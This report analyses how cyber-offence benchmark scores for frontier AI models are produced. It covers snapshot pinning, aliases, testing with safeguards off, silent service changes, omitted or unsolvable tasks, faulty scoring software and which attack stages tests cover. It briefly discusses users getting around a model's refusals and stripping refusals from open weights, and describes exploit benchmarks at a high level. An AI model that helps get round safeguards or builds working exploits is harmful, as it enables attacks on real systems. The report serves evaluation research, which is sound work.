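Some developers deal with this by testing several checkpoints and reporting the best result. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the document in which it describes the model and its tests, states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Some of the figures for dangerous capabilities, however, are the highest across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. With snapshots m₁ to m_J, such a figure obeys

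$$\max_j S(m_j,t) \le \max_j C(m_j,t)$$

and the right-hand side belongs to whichever snapshot was best. In an invented example, three snapshots score 40%, 55% and 45%, and the developer releases the one with 45%. Reporting 55% is sensible for deciding how well to guard the models inside the company. For the released model, the sound floor from these tests is 45%, and the extra ten points may describe a model that nobody outside can use.

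### The weights and the deployed system

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Customers use a service built around those weights. Abraham and Bucknall place most of that service in what they call the system layer: hidden instructions to the model (the system prompt), classifiers that block certain requests or answers, access to tools and search, limits on computing, and routing, which decides which model handles a request. A provider can change any of these without changing the weights. The same weights may also behave differently in a chatbot than through an API, the interface other programs use to call the model.

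For cyber tests, the most important part of the service is the safeguards. Evaluators who want to know what a model is capable of often test it with its cyber safeguards off, since a refusal would otherwise count as a failure. Such a score describes the weights. What a member of the public can obtain from the service is a separate quantity, and the two obey different inequalities. Let S_off and S_on be the true success rates with safeguards off and on. C_weights is the best rate that someone could reach with full control of the model, and C_user the best rate for someone who has to go through the service. With equal resources,

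$$S_{\text{on}} \le C_{\text{user}} \le C_{\text{weights}}, \qquad S_{\text{off}} \le C_{\text{weights}}$$

The most a public user can achieve (C_user) cannot exceed the most that someone with full control of the weights can achieve (C_weights), because the person with full control could restore the safeguards and do whatever the user did. The score with safeguards off (S_off), however, could be higher or lower than C_user. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of tasks with safeguards off and 5% with them on. Someone with the weights can then solve at least 60%, and a public user at least 5%. A user skilled at getting around the safeguards might reach 40%, and neither test would show it. The two scores therefore don't establish that public users can reach 60%, or that they can't exceed 5%.

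Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with two levels of safeguards. Under the same protocol, a difference between their scores would reflect the safeguards and chance, not underlying ability. A score obtained with the lighter safeguards can serve as a lower bound on the model's ability, but users of the more restricted product may not get that level of performance.

"Safeguards off" can mean different things. A developer can switch off a classifier without changing the model's weights. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so testing a model without it requires an earlier checkpoint or a specially trained variant. That variant is, strictly, a different model. Its score is good evidence of what a thief could do after stealing the released weights and training away the refusals, but it isn't automatically a lower bound for the released checkpoint.

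Scores with safeguards on also depend on request settings, such as the amount of reasoning allowed. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models in about 1.35 million requests. Some Claude models refused requests about two of the dilemmas, which concerned veterinary medicine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate these two when extended reasoning was off or effort was set to low. With a fixed reasoning budget, it refused none of the 480. Huang collected the answers in the same period, so a change in the service over time is an unlikely explanation. Moral dilemmas are very different from cyberattacks, and the size of the effect may not carry over. But the result shows that a refusal rate measured at one setting can be badly wrong for another setting of the same model.

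### Aliases and snapshots

A tester who calls a model through an API specifies it with an identifier. Some identifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07, are snapshots, which are meant to refer to one fixed version for as long as they exist. Others, such as gpt-5, are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. Aliases are convenient for customers who always want the current model, but two test runs under the same alias may use different models.

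Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat had pointed to ten documented releases over nineteen months. A cyber score published with only the name "deepseek-chat" could belong to any of them, unless the tester also gave a date and the reader looked it up in DeepSeek's release notes. Google states that an auto-updated Gemini alias points to the latest stable model. Groq, which runs other developers' models, redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

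Version pinning means calling a snapshot instead of an alias and reporting which snapshot was used. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed doesn't replace pinning, because these settings only reduce variation between runs of the same version. If the provider swaps the model, the same settings will produce steady output from the new one.

An identifier's form doesn't reliably show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias. Anthropic used to put a date in its snapshot identifiers but stopped with the Claude 4.6 generation, and it documents the new dateless identifiers as fixed too. Abraham and Bucknall report this change, but elsewhere in the same paper they mistakenly give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias. Other readers of a results table can hardly be expected to avoid a mistake made by two researchers who study the subject. A tester has to check the provider's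 documentation and report what the provider promised at the time.

### What nine providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall looked for a public chain of custody, meaning a documented link between the model in a safety evaluation and the model that customers call. They scored OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21 on 29 questions, using public documents, archived web pages and ordinary API access. One person assigned the scores, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each one.

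| What the audit looked for | Providers |
|---|---|
| Identifiers with a date or version in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central public list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the fixed identifier it covers | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to link an API response to the evaluation of that model | 0 of 9 |

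A date in a model name suggests a fixed version, but four of the nine providers do not document an identifier that customers can pin. Testers who use a dated name from one of those four are assuming from the name alone that the model will not change.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 runs to about forty pages and gives safety results by category, but it does not link the tested systems to dated versions of the model. It calls those systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. A customer therefore cannot tell whether the results describe the snapshot in use. Anthropic is the partial exception in the table, because it documents fixed identifiers and, for Opus 4.7, names the released snapshot as the one it evaluated.

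The zero in the last row depends on how strictly one reads the criterion. *Silent Updates* defines it as an outsider's ability to map an API response to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it, using only public information. Anthropic's customers can arguably do this for Opus 4.7 by matching the name. When scoring, however, Abraham and Bucknall asked for a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use are the ones that were evaluated. The identifier in an API response can't prove this, because the provider writes it. The zero therefore means that outsiders must trust every provider's claim that the system in use is the one evaluated. It doesn't mean that nobody can find out which evaluation a model name refers to, or that the evaluations are poor.

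Providers announce new models more reliably than they announce changes to existing ones. Eight of the nine providers keep public release notes, but only three or four document how the behaviour of particular versions changes (the paper gives both numbers), and two flag safety-relevant changes. Chatbots are even harder to trace, because none of the seven providers that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

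Independent testing could fill part of the gap, but six of the nine providers have terms of service that either forbid benchmarking or contain clauses against competing products that could also cover benchmarking. The audit covers only public disclosure, so a provider with a poor score may keep excellent internal records, and a government institute with special access may know exactly which checkpoint it has tested.

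### Changes under an unchanged name

Whether this affects results depends on how often a model's behaviour changes while its identifier stays the same. The measurements of this come from outside cybersecurity, and factors other than a change of model could also explain them.

Huang tracked Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the identifier claude-sonnet-4-6. Over seven weeks, the model's bias towards whichever answer came first fell by 0.091 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The model also began refusing the veterinary dilemmas between two rounds of data collection. How much it reasoned, when free to choose, was the least stable part of its behaviour.

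If Anthropic kept its promise of a fixed snapshot, the weights did not change, and the cause lies in the service around them. A provider can alter refusals and the amount of reasoning without changing the weights. The tester's software could also be the cause. Huang found that command-line clients add text to every request, and that one client had noticeably changed a Gemini model's answers. He therefore collected the answers for the seven-week comparison through the same channel. This makes the client an unlikely cause, but it does not show which part of Anthropic's service changed.

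A changed answer can also be due to chance. Huang sent identical questions to other models twice, days or weeks apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 85.6% of the time, more likely because its answers vary from one request to the next than because the model drifted. Its agreement was no better after three days (82.5%) than after about two weeks (85.7%), and its average position on the dilemmas hardly moved. A tester who saw only two of its answers could not distinguish this variation from an update.

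*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a much larger shift. Liu used GPT-4o, under the snapshot identifier gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to judge other answers. A program choosing among eleven prompt styles came to favour those the judge preferred. Liu then measured how far preferences formed on text tasks carried over to visual tasks, on a scale where 0 means no carry-over and values above 0.5 mean a substantial amount. The average over eight runs was 1.18 in May 2026, but in June all eight runs scored exactly 0. Liu calls a silent update by OpenAI the only plausible explanation.

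At least two other explanations are plausible. Liu reached the model through a proxy, a third-party service that forwards requests, and the proxy may have switched models or handled requests differently. The experiment may also have had a fault. Eight results of exactly zero are surprising for such a random process, but they would be expected if the judge's verdicts never reached the program and its preferences stayed where they began.

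A later run makes the update less plausible. On 27 June, Liu repeated the test through another service with the same snapshot identifier and again found strong carry-over, with an average of 1.25. For an update to explain this, OpenAI would have had to change the snapshot and change it back within weeks, or serve different versions through different routes. Liu describes one of the later runs as a replication on the official API, but states elsewhere in the paper that nobody attempted one. The results are weak evidence that OpenAI changed the model, but better evidence that a pinned identifier gives little assurance of which version is being tested when the tester reaches the model through a third party.

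Chatbot users cannot choose a fixed snapshot of the model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily questions to several chatbots, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5. When asked when its training knowledge ended, Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026. On six days in September it gave the end of August, and its other answers changed on exactly those days. Its average score for a set of proposed reforms was 3.41 on those six days, against 3.67 on the 23 days when it gave January. If only chance were at work, a difference this large would have a probability of 0.0004.

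The date the model gave and the tone of its answers changed closely enough together to suggest that Anthropic was serving another model or configuration under the same name. However, a model's account of its own training is unreliable, and a new system prompt could have changed both. The change was not a switch to Sonnet 5.5, which gave June 2026 when it appeared on 28 September. A chatbot user could have noticed the change only by asking the model about itself.

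These cases don't show how much a change in the model would move a cyber score. A small shift in how the model ranks possible answers may have no effect on a 32-step attack. New refusals could turn every success into a failure, and a change in how much the model reasons could greatly affect results on long tasks. An evaluator whose tests run for weeks can check for such changes by running the same few tasks at the beginning and the end, with enough attempts to distinguish a change from ordinary variation.

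### What pinning secures, and what open weights change

Pinning a test to a specific model snapshot makes results easier to compare. If two teams test the same snapshot and get different scores, they can look for the cause in their protocols, chance or the service rather than in a model update. A team can also repeat its own test later with a better scaffold and attribute any gain to the scaffold. Both uses depend on the provider keeping the snapshot unchanged.

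Even a provider that keeps this promise may change the service. A new classifier can lower a cyber score, or raise it if it is looser than the old one, while the snapshot's name stays the same. The same nominal model also differs between hosts. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so a test of one GPT-5 snapshot could run into refusals on Azure that it would not on OpenAI's API. A result therefore describes a snapshot on a particular host with particular safeguards, and a complete report states all three.

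Snapshots also become unavailable, sometimes on one host before another. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for another eleven months. Once the last host has dropped a closed model, nobody outside the developer can check an old score or find out whether a better protocol would have raised that lower bound.

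Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log any change to a system prompt, classifier, routing policy or computing limit, update their documentation when behaviour drifts beyond a set amount, and run a full new evaluation when a capability shifts past a threshold or a dangerous one appears. The logging rule is the most useful for cyber scores, because readers could check whether anything had changed since the test. The rule on capabilities is harder to apply, because somebody must already have measured the new capability to know that it has crossed the threshold, and for a long cyber range that measurement is most of the evaluation.

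Open weights remove several of these problems. Anyone can download the files, compute a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the files do), and repeat the test years later on the same model. No provider can retire that copy or alter it without the change being detectable. Testers can also inspect the model directly. Huang, for example, read the answer probabilities of two open models, which testers of most closed models can only estimate from repeated answers.

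A tester who rents an open model from a host gets less of this benefit. Together AI states that it serves gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in a compressed number format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights. Replicate, another host, identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old deployments available. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link they found between a name and a fixed version, and it shows that other companies could provide such a link. Customers still have to trust that the host runs the deployment the hash identifies.

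When a model's weights are open, users can run it without any external classifier and train the refusals away. This largely closes the gap between C_user and C_weights, so a test without safeguards measures what the public can obtain. Users can also train the model further on security work. Each such variant is a new checkpoint, possibly much stronger than the original, and the developer who published the original score may never learn that it exists.

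## How much of the benchmark was run, and did it work?

A percentage score on a cyber benchmark depends on which tasks the tester counted, and readers often can't see which. Some testers leave out tasks they couldn't get running, and some count tasks nobody could have solved. When test software breaks, the scorer may also record a failure on a question the model never received.

### Tasks left out

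CVE-Bench consists of 40 web applications with known, exploitable flaws, but OpenAI runs only 34 of them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) attributes this to "infrastructure challenges porting the eval", meaning trouble getting the tasks to run on the company's own systems. OpenAI repeated the explanation in its 2026 report on GPT-5.5, and neither document lists the six missing tasks.

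Suppose a model solves 30 of the 34 tasks, and the tester reports 88%. If the model would have failed all six missing tasks, its result on the full benchmark would be 30 of 40, or 75%. If it would have solved all six, the result would be 36 of 40, or 90%. For a benchmark of N tasks, of which the tester ran n and the model solved c:

$$\frac{c}{N} \;\le\; \text{result on the full set} \;\le\; \frac{c + (N-n)}{N}$$

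The floor for CVE-Bench as a whole is therefore 75%. The 88% is a floor only for the 34 tasks that the tester ran.

If the tester had chosen the six missing tasks at random, a result of 30 out of 34 would support a higher floor of about 33 in 40, or 82.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the model could solve only 32 of the 40 tasks, the chance that at least 30 of them would be among the 34 that were run is about 1%. With 33 solvable tasks, the chance is about 5%.

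Missing tasks can be treated as random only if the reason they are missing is unrelated to how hard they are for the model. That is doubtful for tasks that were difficult to port. An application that is awkward to install may be large or made of many parts, which could make it harder to attack, or old and badly maintained, which could make it easier. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this without the names of the six tasks. Leaving tasks out also weakens the benchmark's design. Kang, who helped build CVE-Bench, explains that its developers took critical flaws in open-source software from a fixed range of dates to avoid a biased sample.

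In OpenAI's own cyber ranges, the added scenarios were clearly not like the earlier ones. In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 11 scenarios, or 72.7%. By the GPT-5.5 report, the suite had 15 scenarios, and OpenAI gave the same model 53.3%, or 8 of 15. The formula above, applied in December to four unseen scenarios, would have given a range of 53% to 80%, and the later score was at the bottom of that range. OpenAI may have added the new scenarios because they were harder, and a reader who had treated the original 11 as a random sample would have been far too optimistic.

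Leaving tasks out can also lower a score. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, ran only its medium and hard challenges on GPT-5.2-Codex. The model scored 80% on finding and exploiting flaws, and would presumably have scored higher with the easy challenges included.

The floor for a full benchmark is useless when most of the questions are missing. SecBench's developers report 47,910 security questions but have released 3,000. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) used the 661 that are multiple-choice questions in English. A model that answered all 661 correctly would have a floor of 1.4% on the full set.

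In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts at a new AISI range, while an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. Counting the lost attempt as a failure gives a success rate of at least 11/12, or about 92%, over the planned twelve. Such losses may not be random, because longer attempts are more exposed to outages and failed attempts tend to be long. On ExploitGym, for example, Mythos Preview averaged 55 minutes when it succeeded and 102 minutes over all attempts.

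Omitting tasks matters little when comparing models tested on the same subset. If OpenAI dropped the same six of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks every time, its scores for successive models are comparable with each other, but not with another laboratory's score on all 40.

### Tasks with no solution

In ExploitGym, the model must turn a known flaw into control of a program, which not every flaw allows. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ExploitGym* that some failures may come from flaws that nobody can exploit. They don't have a working exploit for every task, so they can't say which ones. In private correspondence with Epoch AI, they estimated that 60 to 70% of the 898 flaws permit full exploitation in the default setting, where the usual protections are off. Epoch AI takes the middle of that range and uses 0.65 × 898, or about 584, as the denominator.

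| Tasks in the denominator | Mythos Preview (157 solved) | GPT-5.5 (120 solved) |
|---|---|---|
| All 898 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| 629 (if 70% are solvable) | 25.0% | 19.1% |
| 584 (Epoch AI's choice) | 26.9% | 20.6% |
| 539 (if 60% are solvable) | 29.1% | 22.3% |

Changing the denominator changes every score but not the order of the models or the ratios between their scores. Epoch AI found that its results were not sensitive to the exact number of solvable tasks, as long as at least half were solvable.

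The unadjusted 17.5% is a safer lower bound than the 26.9%, which depends on an estimate that nobody has checked task by task. The 17.5% holds however many of the 898 tasks are solvable, because removing impossible ones can only raise the percentage. Across all the paper's runs, including some with six hours per task, the models together solved 239 different tasks. At least 239 are therefore solvable, so Mythos Preview's 157 successes are at most 66% of the solvable tasks.

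The denominator matters more as scores rise. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives a score of 42.4% for that model on ExploitGym. With a ceiling of 65%, the model has already reached about two thirds of the possible score. A reader who did not know about the ceiling would think most of the benchmark remained unsolved, and would expect it to separate strong models for much longer than it will.

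The impossible tasks are probably not spread evenly. Some of the Linux kernel tasks come from kernelCTF, a Google programme that collects flaws together with working exploits, so those should be solvable. Others come from tools that find crashes automatically, and Wang and colleagues note that such crashes are often shallow. Applying the 65% ceiling to the kernel tasks or the browser tasks alone could therefore be badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they considered a flaw unexploitable. They must sometimes have been right, but they still scored zero on those tasks.

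Two percentages for the same model can differ widely even when the number of tasks is the same. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 25.95% on ExploitGym. Out of 898 tasks, that would be 233, nearly twice the 120 in the paper. A longer time limit, a better scaffold or a different rule for success could explain the difference. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 recovered the flag 210 times, but Wang and colleagues did not count 90 of those because the model had used a flaw other than the assigned one.

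CyberGym, in which the model has to trigger a known flaw from a description, has a smaller problem of the same kind. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym*, wrote the descriptions from developers' notes on their patches and used GPT-4.1 to remove cases where the notes were too vague. When people checked 300 of the cases, the filter had a precision of 96%. Epoch AI independently found that roughly 5% of the descriptions were not specific enough, close to the 4% that the check implies, and therefore treats 95% as the maximum score. Tasks with vague descriptions are not strictly impossible, since a model might still find the right flaw by luck.

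Epoch AI suspects that the real ceiling is lower still. CyberGym's prompt does not make it very clear that the model must use only the described flaw. Leading models can crash the program in more than 95% of cases if any flaw counts, and some of their recorded failures are probably crashes from the wrong flaw. The best CyberGym score in Neowin's report is 85.6%, and the remaining 14% may be due to the prompt's wording as much as to any limit of the model.

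### When the test software fails

Berriche and colleagues published the most systematic check of the software behind cyber benchmarks in September 2026. They studied eight benchmarks, with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions in all, and ran ten models on them. These are sets of questions with short answers, on subjects such as rating how serious a flaw is or naming the group behind an attack. Berriche and colleagues describe a score as the end of a chain of five steps:

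$$S_b(m) = A_b\big(E_b(I_b(m,\,P_b(D_b)))\big)$$

D is the set of questions in benchmark b, and P turns them into prompts. I is the procedure for running model m, including limits on its output, and E extracts an answer from that output and scores it. A combines the scores into one number. An error in any step can change the final score even if the model stays the same.

For each benchmark, they rebuilt both the procedure the developers described and the one in the released code, noted where the two differed, and changed one setting at a time where possible. Some changes only required rescoring stored answers, which isolates the effect exactly, while others required new answers from the model. They found 15 kinds of fault. Every benchmark had at least two of them, and counting each kind once per benchmark gives 34 cases. The documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings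 that determine the scores (nine per benchmark).

SecEval, with 2,189 questions, is the clearest case. Its code limits each answer to five tokens, enough for a letter. Berriche and colleagues reached GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which requires a limit of at least 16 tokens and rejected every request. The scorer then searched the error messages for answer letters, a few of which happened to be correct, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. None of the other nine models had this problem, so a table of results would have shown one of the strongest models in last place.

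Other faults in the audit had effects of similar size.

| Benchmark and model | The setting | Score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | Output limit below the host's minimum | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | Output ended at the first line break, before any answer | 0% | 85.9% |
| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | Scorer required an exact match; afterwards, only the right beginning | 0.3% | 80.0% |
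| CTI-Bench root-cause task, Gemma-4 | Scorer skipped unreadable answers; afterwards, counted them as wrong | 100% | 0.2% |

Gemma-4 got a perfect score because only two of its answers to 1,000 questions were readable, and both were correct. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%, which is a valid lower bound but a poor estimate of the model's ability. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% after Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts and the way answers were extracted. An unreadable answer or a rejected request is best treated as a missing task. All 2,189 tasks were missing for GPT-5.4 on SecEval, so the run supported no conclusion. Its 0.3% score was not even a valid lower bound, because the model had produced none of the answers the score was based on.

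The audit also found errors in the answer keys. Berriche and colleagues picked out 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated checker with search access examined 998 of them and confirmed that the key was wrong for 238 (24%). These questions were chosen because they looked suspicious, so the share of wrong keys across the benchmarks is probably much lower.

Rankings also changed when Berriche and colleagues reran the models with their own test software, which applies the same settings to every benchmark as far as the tasks allow. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On SecEval, the old and new rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.03). On the security questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the order partly reversed (−0.47), and all four models specialised for security dropped. The new rankings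 are not necessarily the right ones. Their software uses a language model to judge answers, for instance, and the researchers accept that other choices would be defensible.

Nobody has carried out a comparable audit of CTFs or cyber ranges. Berriche and colleagues do not claim that their failure rates hold beyond the eight benchmarks, and a test scored by a hidden flag avoids many of the problems of extracting answers from a model's output. However, output limits, stop signals and rejected requests can cause errors in any test, and large developers also make such mistakes. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and corrected its results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, on 22 September because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Berriche and colleagues recommend that testers keep the raw outputs and publish the share of invalid responses. Either precaution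 would have exposed the problem with the SecEval result at once.

### Gaps in the table of models and tasks

Comparisons of many models rarely have a result for every model on every task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page records how ten agents (each a model with a scaffold) did on 24 tasks, which come from real flaws that companies paid people to report. Only 28% of the 240 agent-task pairs have a result.

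Seven of the ten agents have a perfect average, including one that runs Llama 4 Maverick, which the page ranks above Claude Code at 91%. The most likely explanation is that the record contains mainly successful runs. Of the twelve tasks with individual results on the page, seven have a result from only one agent, and six of those seven results are successes. If failures are more likely to be missing, averages over the filled cells can't be used to rank the agents. Depending on the missing results, the share of successes over the whole table could be anything from about a quarter to nearly 100%.

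Epoch AI faced a similar problem when it built the Cyber-ECI, the index it used to compare the versions of Mythos Preview. Developers choose which benchmarks to run, and some tests are private. For example, all the results on OpenAI's internal cyber ranges come from the company's own reports. A plain average would therefore favor models that were run on easy tests.

The standard solution is to fit a curve that links all the scores. Each model m gets one number for its ability, θ, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty d, a steepness a and a maximum achievable score u:

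$$\text{score}(m,b) \approx u_b \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(\theta_m - d_b)}}$$

Suppose two benchmarks have the same steepness and a maximum of 100%. Model A scores 50% on the easier one and 20% on the harder one, so its odds of success fall by a factor of four, from 1:1 to 1:4. Model B has a score only on the easier one, 80%, or odds of 4:1. The curve divides B's odds by the same factor, which gives 1:1, or a predicted score of 50% on the harder benchmark. This prediction could be too high or too low, so unlike a measured score it is not a lower bound. Epoch AI describes the Cyber-ECI as a modified version of its existing index method, and any index of this type depends on the same few assumptions.

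Berriche and colleagues found some support for describing a model's cyber ability with one number, since a single underlying factor accounted for 95% of the variation in scores across their 23 tasks. But in two pairs of tasks on nearly the same subject, the two tasks ranked the ten models quite differently, partly because their scoring rules were incompatible. The ExploitGym results also fit a single number imperfectly. Mythos Preview solved more tasks than GPT-5.5 overall, but GPT-5.5 led on the Linux kernel by 22 to 12. Each model had one attempt per task, so luck may account for part of that lead. One number seems good enough to tell weak models from strong ones, but much less reliable for ordering two strong models that took different tests.

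The maximum score has to be right too. If only 65% of the tasks on a benchmark are solvable, a model that scores 62% is close to the maximum, but a curve that tops out at 100% would place it near the middle. Epoch AI needs the maximum score for every benchmark, and it left out some of Anthropic's newer results on building exploits partly because that maximum was unclear.

Each benchmark must also be run under the same protocol for every model. The Cyber-ECI includes some scores that count the best of 8, 12 or 16 attempts and others from single attempts. This does little harm if every model on a given benchmark had the same number of attempts, because the benchmark then just appears easier. Using OpenAI's 34-task version of CVE-Bench also does little harm, because all the CVE-Bench scores in the index come from that version. When OpenAI rebuilt its set of CTFs, Epoch AI treated the old and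 new versions as separate benchmarks to keep the protocol the same within each.

Finally, whether a score is missing must not depend on what it would have been, once the index has accounted for the model's ability. Developers' choices can violate this condition. OpenAI skipped its CTFs for GPT-5.5 Pro because GPT-5.5 had already come close to the maximum. That gap is harmless because the missing score is easy to predict, but a developer that left out a disappointing result would make its model look stronger. At least one gap in the Cyber-ECI probably makes a model look weaker. The index scores the Cooling Tower range by the average number of steps completed, and AISI did not publish that average for the April version of Mythos Preview, so Epoch AI could not include the model's three completions of the range.

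## Which parts of a real attack do the tests leave out?

A benchmark can run in full on working software and still cover only a small part of what an attacker has to do. An attack on an organisation typically has six stages. The attacker finds a flaw in a program the organisation uses, builds an exploit that uses the flaw to take control of the program, and gains entry to the network. The attacker then moves from machine to machine, tries to avoid detection, and reaches the goal, such as stealing data or shutting down equipment. Real attacks don't always follow this order, and some skip stages. For instance, an intruder with a stolen password may not need an exploit.

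The table below shows which of these stages each of nine tests covers. "Given" means the testers supply the result of a stage, for example by describing the flaw or starting the model inside the network.

| Test | Finding a flaw | Building an exploit | Gaining entry | Moving through a network | Avoiding detection | Reaching a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Partly | Crash only | No | No | No | No |
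| ExploitGym | Given | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ExploitBench | Given | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| BountyBench | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| AISI's CTF tasks | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The Last Ones | Yes | Yes | Given | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cooling Tower | Yes | Yes | Given | Yes | No | Yes |
| CyScenarioBench | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| FrontierCyber | Yes | Yes | Some tasks | Some tasks | Planned | Yes |

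CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber come from Irregular, the security company that tests models for OpenAI. The entries for CyScenarioBench are partly guesses, because Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes it only in general terms, as a set of attacks that a model has to carry out from start to finish. Lee and Brumley explain that BountyBench has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching a flaw, so a model can pass one without the others.

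Two tests with the same entry can still give the model different amounts of help. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues give the model a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default they withhold the patch. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley show the model the patch, but it has to work out how to trigger the flaw. ExploitBench also leaves on all the usual defences of the browser component it tests, whereas the main ExploitGym results come from programs with these defences off. Turning them on lowers ExploitGym success rates substantially, though not to zero.

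The table also leaves out some skills that attackers use. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, which lists the skills the company considers worth testing, includes gathering public information about a target's staff, deceiving people with fake messages, and hiding who was responsible after an attack is discovered. These skills are hard to test in a sealed environment because it has no staff to deceive or investigators to mislead.

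### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Public benchmarks measure exploitation much better than discovery, for which Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark in June 2026. CyberGym does not test discovery at Level 1, the setting most developers use, because the model starts from a description of the flaw. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, reports that the best systems scored about 20% at this level when the benchmark appeared in June 2025, that Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and that several companies now claim more than 90%.

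Some tests require discovery, but each has a drawback. In Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, the model gets the code of 405 smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain, and has to find and exploit the flaw in each. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview exploited every flaw Anthropic tested it on, so this benchmark can't measure further progress. Anthropic also has a private test in which the model has to find flaws in open-source programs. Causing a crash earns the lowest level of credit. Mythos 5 caused one in 80% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. The gap between the last two suggests a real advance in discovery, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it, and causing a crash also takes some skill at exploitation.

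Field reports differ on how well Mythos Preview finds software flaws. Reported flaws rose steeply after its release, yet it found only one minor flaw in curl. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that it was more advanced at finding flaws than earlier tools. Mozilla, by contrast, rated it as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks credited leading models, including OpenAI's as well as Mythos Preview, with a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI cautions that these partners received free credits from Anthropic and are not neutral.

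The reports are compatible because they concern different questions. The rise in reported flaws may partly reflect extra spending, while the curl result depends on what earlier tools had left behind. If curl had only a few flaws left, even a much better model would have found only a few. To separate these effects, a tester would have to run an old and a new model on the same unexamined code with the same budget. In a related test, AISLE, a startup, showed small open models several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and it claims that the models recognised them. But recognising a flaw is easier if someone has already picked out the code that contains it, so this is weak evidence that small models could have found the flaws unaided.

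Benchmarks also tend to ignore false alarms. CyberGym's scorer checks whether the model triggered the flaw, but not how many nonexistent flaws it pursued first. In practice, a person has to examine every report. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, and a benchmark that counts only successes would miss both. depthfirst wants testers to report false alarms per confirmed flaw. It also recommends CyberGym-E2E, a newer benchmark from the group behind CyberGym, with 920 tasks in which the model has to find the flaw, demonstrate it and write a patch.

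### Runs that stop early

In a test with several stages, a model can show a later skill only if it gets through the earlier stages. If q_j is the chance of passing stage j for a model that has reached it, the chance of completing all k stages is

$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_k$$

and a tester can estimate q_j only from the attempts that reached stage j. When every attempt fails at the first stage, the test gives no estimate of any later skill.

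Cooling Tower did not measure the first Mythos Preview checkpoint's skill at industrial attacks because the model stalled in the office part of the range. The later checkpoint's completions of the range don't show how the first would have done if it had reached the industrial part.

A test can understate a model's skill at the later stages of an attack even if the model sometimes reaches them. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting through the office part and a 90% chance of finishing the industrial part once it arrives. It completes the whole attack 18% of the time. In ten attempts, only about two will reach the industrial equipment, and there is an 11% chance that none will. The tester would think the model is weak, even though it is excellent at attacking industrial equipment and is held back only by the office part.

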